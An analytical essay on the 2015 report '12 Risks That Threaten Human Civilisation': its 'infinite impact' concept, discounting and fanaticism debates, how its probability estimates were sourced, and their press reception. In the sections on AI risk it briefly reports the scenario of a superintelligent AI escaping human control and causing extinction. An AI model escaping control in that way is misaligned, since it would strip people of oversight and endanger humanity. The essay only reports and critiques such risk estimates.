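# "Infinite impact" and the probability estimates in the 2015 report "12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation"

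## What the authors meant by "infinite impact"

In February 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The report covers dangers that could end civilisation or kill everyone, including nuclear war, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. It proposes treating these dangers as a separate category of risks with a potentially "infinite impact". It lists twelve and gives rough probabilities for most of them.

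Pamlin managed the Foundation's work on global risks, and Armstrong was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks under Pamlin's direction. Pamlin wrote and edited the rest, so the arguments for the concept are mostly his. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, helped develop the method for selecting the risks.

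According to the executive summary, the Foundation, which László Szombatfalvy started and chaired, wanted to make the greatest threats to humanity better known and to find new models of global governance. Pamlin similarly wanted decision-makers to acknowledge the category and act on it, and he called the probabilities placeholders for later work to improve. He also named two tests for the concept. The first is whether such a category exists, and the second, which is much harder to pass, is whether the concept helps anyone deal with the risks in it.

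### Risk, tails and thresholds

The report defines risk as probability multiplied by impact. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100,000 are therefore equal risks, because each has an expected loss of $10,000. For any hazard, one can draw a curve showing the probability of each size of impact, with impact increasing to the right. Most of the area under the curve usually lies around a hump of likely outcomes. The thin stretch at the far right, where impacts are huge and improbable, is called the tail.

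Pamlin places infinite impacts far out in the tail of the probability distribution and argues that common research practices hide them. Scientists who report a 95 per cent confidence interval leave out the ends of the distribution. He complains that most reports on climate impacts omit warming beyond five or six degrees from their tables, although research by the UN's climate panel often put the probability of such impacts between 1 and 5 per cent.

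"12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation" defines an infinite impact as one where civilisation "collapses to a state of great suffering and does not recover", or where all human life ends. The infinite threshold (in full, the "infinite impact threshold") is an impact that can start a chain of events leading first to a collapse of civilisation and later, possibly, to an infinite impact. A civilisation collapse is "a drastic decrease in human population size and political/economic/social complexity", worldwide and for an extended time. Pamlin adapted this last definition from Jared Diamond, the author of *Collapse*.

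Pamlin concedes that none of the twelve risks is likely to cause an infinite impact directly, and that some are probably physically incapable of it. They qualify because each could push societies and ecosystems to a threshold from which events might lead to the worst outcome. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, but experts whom the authors consulted suggested the fairly quick death of two billion people as a tentative figure. Pamlin expects the threshold to fall as societies become less resilient.

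The report's definition varies. An endnote changes the fall in population "and" complexity to a fall in population "and/or" complexity, so a world that lost its institutions but kept its people would count as collapsed. Elsewhere the report defines an infinite impact as the end of human civilisation or human life, without mentioning suffering or failure to recover. Under that looser definition, a dark age of a thousand years followed by a full recovery might qualify. The full definition is the one to use, because Pamlin's reason for the word "infinite" is that the result is irreversible.

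### Where the idea came from

Pamlin begins the history of the concept with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Edward Teller's rough calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. According to Pamlin, Robert Oppenheimer halted the project to have them checked. The resulting document, LA-602, concluded that Teller was wrong. The blog post *Don't Worry* credits the document to Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, but Pamlin does not mention Teller's part in writing it. Pamlin focuses on the ending, where the three physicists called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They had to assess the danger by calculation, because an experiment that ignited the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

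Pamlin took the term "risk of ruin" from insurance and finance, where it means the chance of losing all one's capital. Society survives the ruin of a company, so he reserves his category for ruin on the scale of humanity. Four months before the report appeared, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) made a very similar argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, and they meant "infinite" literally. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite, so any non-zero probability of it is infinitely bad and no finite gain can balance it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to such risks.

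Taleb and colleagues also stress that repetition raises the chance of ruin. If each exposure has a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of ruin at least once in *n* independent exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A gamble with a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable if taken once, but the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent over 10,000 rounds and above 99 per cent over 50,000. This is a good reason to worry about small risks that people run repeatedly, and it applies equally if ruin is very bad rather than infinitely bad.

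The step to infinity is weaker because it requires an endless future, which humanity does not have. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will inevitably go extinct sooner or later, which is one reason she does not simply equate existential catastrophe with extinction. An early extinction would take away only the finite time between it and the later extinction that would have happened anyway.

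### Existential risk and the other names

The closest earlier concept is "existential risk", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Armstrong's institute. By the definition Pamlin gives in an endnote, existential risks threaten the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent destruction of its potential for desirable development. Pamlin credits Bostrom with inspiring much of the work but chose not to use the term. He says that academics also use "existential" for effects on a single person's life, and that he wanted a tool for policy-makers, whereas Bostrom's concept was philosophical.

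He also rejected several other names. "Global catastrophic risk" was too vague, since people used it for anything from a few thousand deaths to the end of civilisation. "Apocalyptic risk" sounded religious, "extinction risk" was a term from biology, and "unacceptable risk" implied a judgement that he thought citizens should make. He liked "infinite" because many of the difficulties with these risks arise in economic theory, and because he thought the word was value-neutral. Still, he called "infinite risk" only the least bad name in some settings, preferred "xrisks" or "human risk of ruin" in others, and left the choice to other people.

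Pamlin's more substantial claim is that his category is a subset of existential risk. He draws three nested circles, with global catastrophic risks on the outside, existential risks within them and his list at the centre.

The claim holds for the outcomes, since extinction and a collapse into suffering without recovery both fall under Bostrom's definition. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* describes his category as also including some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". For example, a stable world dictatorship that destroyed humanity's potential but kept its cities and factories running would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not be an infinite impact because civilisation would not have collapsed.

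Not all twelve risks clearly fit these definitions. One is "future bad global governance", and Armstrong's examples of it are a failure to relieve absolute poverty and the building of a global totalitarian state. Continued poverty need not be permanent or end in collapse, so by itself it meets neither Bostrom's definition nor Pamlin's. Humanity can also recover from a disaster that crosses the infinite threshold, which would make the disaster a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The probability of crossing the threshold therefore belongs in the outer circle, and only the probability of infinite impact belongs in the inner ones.

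The central circle is small partly because Pamlin includes only risks whose probability or impact people can influence. A nearby gamma-ray burst is therefore excluded, however many people it would kill. This criterion is sensible for a list of things to work on, but it also means that a new invention could bring a danger into the category without changing how severe it is.

### The ethical argument

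Pamlin's moral case starts from the idea that a very small group of people alive today can decide the fate of every later generation. To show how much of human history could lie ahead, he compares 12,000 years of settled agriculture with an assumed further 50 million years of humanity. History so far is then 0.024 per cent of the total, equivalent to less than nine days of a 100-year life counted from conception.

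Pamlin adds a thought experiment about a game of Russian roulette in which a loss kills everyone. He asks what probability of losing you would accept, and for how much money. He thinks most people would call the game unethical at any odds and for any prize. Many would add that no single person may make such a choice, since the others at risk have no say and most of those who stand to lose are future people who would never be born.

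The report takes two more arguments, lightly reworded, from a paper by Bostrom. The first is that trial and error cannot work when the first error leaves no chance to try again, so societies must act on foresight and pay for prevention before they have seen the harm. The second is that people cannot rely on the institutions, morals and fears they developed while surviving other kinds of disaster, because these are likely to be poorly suited to this kind.

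These are good arguments for prevention, but none of them depends on the loss being infinite. They depend on it being irreversible, and an irreversible loss can be finite. The roulette example also applies less widely than Pamlin suggests. A player can refuse to play, but humanity can't refuse every gamble, because it already faces asteroids and supervolcanoes, and some of the technologies that might protect it bring dangers of their own.

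### The economic argument

Discounting gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $52 billion today, and the same loss five centuries from now counts as about $380,000. Economists defend discounting by arguing that money has other productive uses, which can leave later generations better off. Pamlin answers that an infinite impact would leave no later generations to compensate. Society itself would be gone, so the loss is also more than a matter of individual preference.

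Pamlin notes that Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, the best-known opponents in the dispute over discount rates for climate policy, both left a possible infinite climate impact out of their debate. He does borrow a pair of graphs from Nordhaus, which show that with a sharp tipping point at 3.5°C, the cheapest temperature target is very close to that point. This suggests that the position of a threshold can matter more than any other assumption. Pamlin objects that discounting makes a distant threshold drop out of the calculation even when present actions push the world over it.

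Pamlin also cites Nordhaus as an example of an economist assuming infinite numbers to make a point, quoting his remark that the sum of undiscounted anxieties about the future would be infinite (1 + 1 + 1 and so on). But Nordhaus meant this as a warning, and went on to say that most of us would then dissolve in a sea of anxiety. The sum is also infinite only if there are infinitely many generations, and Pamlin's own horizon of 50 million years contains half a million.

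Pamlin concludes that cost-benefit tools "seldom make sense" for such risks. His objection is to the discount rate, which an analyst can change. In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan estimate what the world would gain by halving all non-natural catastrophic risk over the next hundred years. They set the discount rate at zero in their main model, then try positive and negative rates, and get large but finite benefits. They also count the American judge Richard Posner among the first to argue that cost-benefit analysis could handle extinction. Pamlin takes the starting figures for his own valuation from Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004).

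### What everyone is worth

Governments put a money value on a life by asking what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $74 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7.4 million to prevent one expected death. Pamlin lists that figure for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Posner used $50,000 per life but suggested that $28 million, which reflects what people would pay to avoid a plane crash, might suit catastrophic risks better.

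Pamlin assumes that humanity lasts 50 million years, with lives of 100 years and a constant population of 6 billion. That makes 500,000 generations and 3 quadrillion people (3 × 10¹⁵).

| Lives counted | Value of a life | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion alive now | $50,000 | $300 trillion |
| 12 billion (Posner's doubling, to stand for all future people) | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| 12 billion | $28 million | $336 quadrillion |
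| 3 quadrillion | $50,000 | $150 quintillion |
| 3 quadrillion | $28 million | $84 sextillion |

The report prints the last figure as $86 sextillion, which is a minor error. Pamlin offers the number for readers who cannot use infinity in a formula, but he calls it very rough and thinks it is far too low. Assuming a billion years instead of 50 million would make it twenty times larger.

The calculation does show how much discounting can shrink the total. If those 3 quadrillion lives were spread evenly over 50 million years, 60 million would begin each year, worth $1.68 quadrillion. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the whole stream would be worth about $56 quadrillion, one and a half million times less than the undiscounted total. That is a third of what the 6 billion people already alive would be worth at the same price per life.

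The number means little as a price. The $28 million comes from the modest sums people pay to reduce small risks, and nobody could pay it outright. Multiplied by 6 billion people, it equals well over a thousand years of world output. Pamlin partly recognises this when he writes that money has no meaning without people to use it.

### If the loss were infinite

An infinite loss is still infinite when multiplied by a probability of one in ten or one in ten million. Halving a risk would then leave the expected loss unchanged, and nobody could use the probabilities that the authors collected to decide which of the twelve risks to tackle first.

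The same problem arises in Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however unlikely it is that God exists. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* gives a standard reply. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also carries some chance of the reward, so its expected value is infinite too. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) applies the problem to climate policy. High emissions might bring runaway warming, but cutting them could conceivably bring a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. If each disaster is infinitely bad, both policies have infinite expected harm, and comparing expected values can't show which is better. The 2015 report raises it too, because Armstrong treats advanced AI both as a possible cause of extinction and as something that could easily combat most of the other risks. Only a comparison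 of probabilities could show whether building it makes things better or worse.

Pamlin says that "infinite impact" is not a mathematical definition, that nothing in reality can be infinite, and that the term is a reminder that these risks are different in kind. But in the same box he writes that "no positive gain can outweigh even a small probability" of such an impact. This is false for a finite loss if the probability is small enough. If the loss is $84 sextillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has an expected cost of $84 billion, which a gain of $100 billion outweighs.

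Philosophers call a similar view fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes it as the thesis that, however bad an outcome is, a minute probability of some sufficiently terrible disaster would be worse. A fanatic can hold this view even if all values are finite, because the disaster can get worse as its probability shrinks. Pamlin's claim is stronger because it fixes one disaster, the end of humanity, and lets its probability be as low as you like. For that claim to hold against every possible gain, the end of humanity must be infinitely bad, or avoiding it must take absolute priority over everything else.

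Refusing to be swayed by tiny probabilities also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something vastly better. Timid theories permit passing up a gain of any size to prevent a tiny increase in risk, as Pamlin's verdict on the roulette game does. The rest reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to rankings that are either inconsistent or absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, and that also depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt. Since every option has such problems,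 Pamlin's position is not foolish, but it is a strong commitment that he makes only in passing.

The best repair that keeps the sentence is to choose whatever makes an infinite impact least probable and consider ordinary gains only to break ties. Probabilities would count again, but any reduction in risk, however slight, would justify any sacrifice. Munthe (2019) describes the consequence in *The Black Hole Challenge*. In ordinary matters, there comes a point when making a decision matters more than learning more about the danger. If the harm is ultimate, that point never seems to arrive, and each such risk would justify spending all available time and money on it. With twelve such risks, a government would spend its whole budget on the first one it noticed.

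Pamlin does not follow such a rule. He suggests that regulators might set an absolute ceiling on impact, beyond which no probability is acceptable. But he grants that some of these risks cannot be eliminated today, and he asks what probability society can accept for now. He would speak of real progress once the probability is "acceptably low, very close to zero". By calling such a probability acceptable, he treats the loss as finite.

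Rendall also recommends this solution. The loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, so a small chance of it can dominate a decision, while a smaller chance still counts for less. This change preserves most of what the authors wanted from the concept. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that a risk of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is far larger than the probabilities that cause the paradoxes. The authors' estimates for infinite impact range from a few in ten million to one in ten, and ordinary multiplication works for all of them.

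If the impact is read as finite, its exact value hardly matters for setting priorities within the list. If all twelve risks would destroy the same future, the loss is the same for each, so their order depends entirely on their probabilities. A risk that is ten times as probable is ten times as serious, whether the future is worth $84 sextillion or a million times that.

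## Where the probability figures came from

The order of the twelve risks depends on their probabilities, so the quality of those estimates matters. Pamlin presents them in a chapter of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* that he believed to be the first overview of its kind. For each risk he looks for two figures: the chance of reaching or exceeding the infinite threshold, tentatively set at two billion deaths, and the chance of an infinite impact. The last column below shows the second figure divided by the first, which is the implied chance that an event reaching the threshold goes on to have an infinite impact.

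| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Implied chance of going from threshold to infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate | – |
| Global system collapse | no estimate | no estimate | – |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1.3% |
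| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Future bad global governance | no estimate | no estimate | – |

The figures cover the next 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200. Pamlin chose a century because even small yearly risks add up over that time. He doubled the period for climate change because decades can pass between an emission and its full effect. The longer period makes climate change look riskier relative to the others. If the risk were spread evenly over the 200 years, the chance of infinite impact from climate change would be 0.005 per cent per century, the same as for nuclear war.

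Only the AI estimate is a range. Every other estimate is a single number, even the one for unknown consequences, which by definition nobody can identify.

### How Pamlin assembled the numbers

Pamlin introduces each figure as the best current estimate "based on available assessments", and usually lists his sources in an endnote. He uses the same words for system collapse and bad governance, where the estimate is "not available". He doesn't say which figure came from which work, or give a rule for choosing, weighting or combining sources, so a reader can't work out how he reached the numbers.

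The evidence is best for asteroids. Pamlin's sources include NASA's table of known objects that might hit the Earth and studies of craters on the Moon and other bodies, from which astronomers infer how often objects of each size arrive. His threshold figure amounts to one impact in a million years, and his infinite-impact figure to one in about 77 million. Both are plausible. Asteroid researchers thought that an object more than 1.5 km wide might kill a quarter of humanity, and put the annual chance of such an impact at one in several hundred thousand. The impact associated with the end of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. But crater counts only show how often impacts happen, so it is still a matter of judgement whether a modern civilisation would collapse after one and whether it would recover.

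For nuclear war, Pamlin lists published analyses of the chance of war, studies of its effects on climate and food, a survey on weapons proliferation and an interview about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. (The text cites the wrong endnote for these.) One of the analyses is by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who also contributed to the project. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) explains that Hellman estimates the chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events in a chain. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but it also multiplies errors. If each of the four probabilities is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high. Beard and colleagues also note that Hellman openly selected his evidence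 to avoid seeming alarmist.

The interview was with Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had modelled a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. He estimated the chance that such a war would leave no survivors at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, or 0.01 to 0.001 per cent. He reasoned mainly from the Toba eruption of about 70,000 years ago, which humanity survived, and said he had never made such an estimate before.

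Pamlin's 0.005 per cent falls inside Oman's range, but Oman assumed that the war had already happened. Multiplying Oman's range by Pamlin's 5 per cent for the threshold gives 0.0005 to 0.00005 per cent, which is ten to a hundred times lower than Pamlin's figure. Pamlin may have added something for a collapse that leaves survivors but no recovery, or he may have treated a conditional probability as unconditional, but his account doesn't show which.

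The pandemic sources show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of model. According to Beard and colleagues, one source, an actuarial model by Ghalid Bagus, assumes that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution. This means that doubling the death toll squares the probability of at least that many deaths. If the chance of at least 100 million deaths were one in 100, the chance of at least 200 million would be one in 10,000, and the chance of at least 400 million would be one in 100 million. Other researchers assume a power law for biological attacks. Under a power law, each doubling divides the probability by the same number, so very large death tolls remain much more likely. Pamlin acknowledges that very few estimates exist for a pandemic that kills two billion people, but he doesn't explain how he reached 5 per cent.

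Two of the source notes are blank. The note for ecological catastrophe contains only the words that introduce a list, but another note, attached to the chapter's heading for that risk, lists three papers on ecosystems and human health, and conversations with Johan Rockström, who directed the Stockholm Resilience Centre and sat on the Foundation's board. The 0.5 per cent figure could have come from any of these.

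The note for the supervolcano is also blank, and no other note gives a source for the figure. Pamlin says only that existing estimates rest on the frequency of past eruptions and are "quite rudimentary". His threshold figure of 0.002 per cent per century means one such event in five million years. That may be right if most very large eruptions would kill far fewer than two billion people. But 0.002 per cent is also the yearly chance of something that happens once in 50,000 years, so an annual rate may have ended up in a table of hundred-year risks. Readers cannot check this without a source. The choice of source could also affect the figure, since estimates of eruption frequency differ. Beard and colleagues report that one widely cited estimate is higher than most others and that volcanologists often consider it pessimistic.

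### The 2008 Oxford survey

Pamlin cites one source for all four risks he classes as emerging: synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences. That source, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), summarises an informal poll they held at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. They asked participants for their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. The table gives the median answers next to Pamlin's figures for the nearest equivalent risk.

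| Cause in the 2008 survey | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Pamlin's threshold / infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.8% / 0.01% (all nanotechnology) |
| Largest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% / 0.01% (all nanotechnology) |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0–10% / 0–10% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1% / 0.01% (synthetic biology) |
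| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 5% / 0.0001% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 5% / 0.005% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | – |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | – |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% | – |

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the medians are too high. They also expected biases such as the tendency to judge a danger more likely when examples come easily to mind. They don't say how many people answered. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than other experts do.

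Since extinction is only one form of infinite impact, the probability of an infinite impact should be at least as high as that of extinction. Pamlin's figures for AI are consistent with this, since the survey's 5 per cent lies in the middle of his range. For synthetic biology, his infinite-impact figure is 200 times lower than the survey's median for extinction. For nanotechnology, it is 500 times lower than the survey's median for extinction by nanotech weapons alone. He lists other works for both risks, which may have led him to lower figures, but he doesn't explain the difference. If he had kept the survey's answer for nanotech weapons, as he roughly did for AI, the two technologies would have about the same probability. AI therefore leads his list partly because of how he treated answers from a single survey.

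He had some information about synthetic biology besides expert opinion. US government laboratories recorded 395 incidents between 2003 and 2009 that might have released dangerous agents, and seven related infections. Such records help estimate how often a pathogen escapes, but not how often an escape would kill billions. He called his own figures for this risk "very high" and hoped that better monitoring would bring them down.

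The estimate for unknown consequences is harder to explain. The survey is its only listed source, yet Sandberg and Bostrom asked no question about unknown risks, although several respondents suggested adding "other risks", including unknowable ones, to the list. The medians for extinction from the eight named causes add up to about 17.6 per cent, which leaves 1.4 points of the 19 per cent for everything else. That remainder matches neither Pamlin's 5 per cent nor his 0.1 per cent. It is also only a rough figure, because medians can't simply be added and the survey counts nuclear wars twice, once separately and once among all wars.

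For AI, Pamlin adds one more source, a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel on the probability of friendly and unfriendly AI, and its readers' comments. Kruel had earlier interviewed 37 experts, and according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, most of them seem to have found it implausible that human-level AI would cause extinction. Even when Kruel asked them to assume that the AI was badly made and able to modify itself, the replies included "zero", "near zero" and "near 1%". Pamlin does not list these interviews. He writes that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of them with "a passion for AI". That description fits his own two sources, but not everyone Kruel interviewed.

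The range also leaves out an estimate by Armstrong, the report's other author. Michael Aird's database of estimates includes a 2014 interview in which Armstrong put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at between a third and a half. Armstrong said that the number fluctuated a lot, and it isn't clear whether he meant only extinction. He didn't write the chapter on probabilities, which may be why his estimate had no visible effect on it.

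### From the threshold to an infinite impact

In the first table, the implied chance of an infinite impact once a risk crosses the threshold ranges from one in 50,000 for a pandemic to certainty for AI. It is one in 1,000 for nuclear war and about one in 77 for an asteroid.

Pamlin explains the two extremes, pandemics and AI. A pandemic kills people but does not directly damage infrastructure or the rest of the ecosystem, so survivors would be in a better position to recover than after a nuclear war or extreme climate change. He calls the AI possibility almost "all or nothing" and says most experts expect any system capable of crossing the threshold to also be capable of an infinite impact, because it would move beyond human control very rapidly.

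The explanation for pandemics is sensible, but Pamlin doesn't apply it consistently. An engineered virus would also leave power stations and farmland intact, yet the implied chance for synthetic biology is 1 per cent, 500 times the figure for a pandemic. A gap that large needs justifying, and Pamlin doesn't justify it. He could have justified part of it by arguing that someone might design a pathogen to be deadlier than any natural one or to attack a vital part of the ecosystem.

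The explanation for AI assumes that the disaster is a superintelligent system escaping control. Armstrong's own chapter also mentions warfare that uses AI, which could kill two billion people and leave the survivors able to rebuild. If that can happen, the threshold figure should be higher than the infinite-impact figure.

### Where AI ranks

If one leaves out AI and adds the other infinite-impact figures, the total is about 0.14 per cent. Unknown consequences account for roughly three-quarters of it. (Three risks have no figure to add, and the climate estimate covers two centuries, so the total is only a rough guide.)

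AI's rank therefore depends on where its true probability falls in the range of 0 to 10 per cent. At zero it ranks last. At 0.01 per cent it ties with climate change, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Above 0.1 per cent it ranks first, and above 0.14 per cent it is more probable than all the other risks combined. At 5 per cent, the middle of the range, it is about 37 times as probable as the rest combined.

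Pamlin doesn't say what the range means. It could show the spread of opinion or an interval he was fairly confident contained the right answer. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, describe ranges with a stated degree of confidence, such as 90 per cent, but Pamlin gives none. They also warn that journalists and policy-makers tend to replace a range with its middle or one of its ends. For AI, the choice of which number to use determines the whole ranking.

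A decision-maker can still use the range by weighting the possibilities. If someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the top figure is right and a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is zero, their overall probability is 1 per cent, seven times the total for all the other risks. Even a one-in-74 chance would make AI equal to the rest combined. Someone who takes the upper end at all seriously will therefore put AI first, but the evidence for it is an informal poll and a blog post.

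The threshold figures vary much less between risks, with climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and unknown consequences all at 5 per cent. If the risks are independent, the nine non-AI estimates imply about a 20 per cent chance of crossing the threshold at least once. On these estimates, most of the danger of a very large catastrophe comes from familiar threats, though AI may account for most of the danger of an infinite impact.

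### The case for publishing rough numbers

Pamlin describes all his placeholder figures as very rough. He says that some deserve "a large grain of salt" and warns that some may change by orders of magnitude.

He also attaches three gauges to each risk. One shows how well researchers understand the sequence of events from today to an infinite impact, another shows how much of the necessary data exists, and the third shows whether the existing estimates are calculations or experts' best guesses. He regards the sequence as essential because without it experts can only make educated guesses about the probability.

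The gauges are useful because two equal figures can have very different support. Nuclear war and unknown consequences both have a 5 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. For nuclear war, researchers know most of the sequence of events, but much of the data is secret or concerns how leaders behave under stress. For unknown consequences, there is no sequence to study and no data. A table that gives only the numbers, like the one above, leaves this information out. The gauges show which figures are less reliable, but not whether a figure might be wrong by a factor of two or a thousand.

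Pamlin published the estimates anyway because he thought the lack of numbers might partly explain the lack of interest in these risks. He accepted that there were good reasons not to try, but thought a poor first estimate would give other researchers something to correct. Rowe and Beard recognise this as a legitimate use of probabilities. A provisional figure can help people coordinate, or raise awareness among those who insist on a number, even if it is inaccurate. Choosing which risk to tackle first requires estimates that rank the risks correctly, and weighing the costs and benefits of a policy requires an accurate estimate. They caution that a bad or overconfident number can do more harm than no number.

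By that standard, the figures were suitable for starting a discussion but less so for setting priorities. The estimate for nuclear war differs from those for climate change, synthetic biology and nanotechnology by only a factor of two, and any of these estimates could change by far more. But Pamlin also wanted stakeholders to begin including the estimates in their strategic assessments, which requires better estimates.

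He was thinking particularly of actuaries. Insurers commonly hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. If the risk of nuclear war is spread evenly over the century, Pamlin's 5 per cent is about one in 2,000 a year, so an insurer following that rule could ignore it. He feared that such a short horizon might increase the danger, because an investment can reduce this year's risks while adding to later ones. He suggested discussing a different standard, under which companies would prepare for any "reasonably foreseeable" event. People would then argue about what counts as foreseeable instead of the exact probability.

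According to the executive summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin planned to improve the placeholder figures in the project's next phase with methods suited to each risk. These included expert elicitation, computer simulations and fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that would have to happen for it to occur.

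## What became of the concept and the figures, 2015 to 2026

Pamlin thought a lack of numbers might partly explain the lack of interest in these risks, but most newspapers that covered his report in February 2015 left out his numbers.

### The press in February 2015

The Financial Times ran the fullest account on 13 February. In *Twelve ways the world could end*, Clive Cookson printed only the infinite-impact probability for each risk, or "n/a" where Pamlin had no estimate. He never mentioned the threshold, so he gave the probability of a global pandemic as 0.0001 per cent and omitted the 5 per cent for a pandemic that kills two billion people. He also left out the 200-year period for the climate figure.

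Cookson kept some of the caveats. He explained that the range for AI was wide because nobody knew whether the danger was real, and he explained why three estimates were missing. He called the figures "very conservative" because one disaster can set off another. That is a fair reason to suspect they are too low, but Pamlin had only called them rough.

Cookson also quoted Armstrong: "Putting the risk of extinction below 5 per cent would be wildly overconfident." This is hard to reconcile with the figures printed below it. Without AI, they add up to about 0.14 per cent, roughly 35 times smaller than Armstrong's minimum, so nearly all of his 5 per cent would have to come from AI or the three risks without estimates.

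Other outlets changed the meaning of the list. The Independent's *12 terrifying ways researchers think human civilisation is most likely to end* (2015) gave no figures and presented the twelve risks as the most probable. Pamlin and his colleagues had chosen them for the size of their possible impact and for whether people could do anything about them, so the list included a supervolcano, with a 0.00003 per cent chance of infinite impact. Grist's *12 ways you and everyone you know could die* counted down to extreme climate change as the "top-rated risk to all life on Earth", but it had only reversed the order in which the report groups its risks. In Pamlin's figures, climate change had the same probability of infinite impact as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and a tenth of the probability for unknown consequences.

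The Daily Mail's story, which a forum user reposted as *First serious scientific assessment of apocalyptic risks has been published*, included none of Pamlin's figures either. It did mention estimates of around 10 per cent for the chance of a nuclear war in the next century. Those estimates cover a nuclear war with any outcome, and 10 per cent is 2,000 times Pamlin's figure for one with infinite impact.

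The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015) also gave no probabilities, but it said that the scenarios were worst cases and that the report suggested ways to avoid them. It presented the AI passage alongside recent warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

A list of twelve vivid dangers was enough to get the press's attention, but policy-makers and insurers, whom Pamlin most wanted to reach, may need numbers before they act.

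### The Foundation changes its terms

There is little sign that the Foundation carried out the next phase, in which Pamlin had planned to refine the placeholder figures. In 2020, Beard and colleagues recommended a structured method "should the Global Challenges Foundation seek to update this research", which suggests they knew of no update by then.

The Foundation's next major report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, produced with researchers in Oxford, used a term that Pamlin had rejected as too vague. The new report made the term more precise by setting a minimum. According to IFLScience, it covered threats that could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, then about 740 million people. This minimum is much lower than two billion deaths, and it drops the idea that had justified "infinite", because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people.

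The best-known number from the 2016 report is a 9.5 per cent chance of human extinction within a century. Robinson Meyer's article in The Atlantic, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), attributed this estimate to the Foundation. It was based on the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, and not on Pamlin's placeholders. The Stern Review had assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. If that risk stays constant, the chance of extinction within 100 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

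Stern assumed a probability of extinction to set a discount rate, because the chance that future people will never exist is one reason to give their welfare less weight. He was not trying to forecast extinction. Rowe and Beard explain that he chose a figure his audience would not find too low, since most of them wanted a higher discount rate. They cite it as an example of a number that helps people agree on an assumption but that others can easily mistake for a prediction. Pamlin had spent several pages arguing against discounting a year before his Foundation took its most quoted probability from a discount rate.

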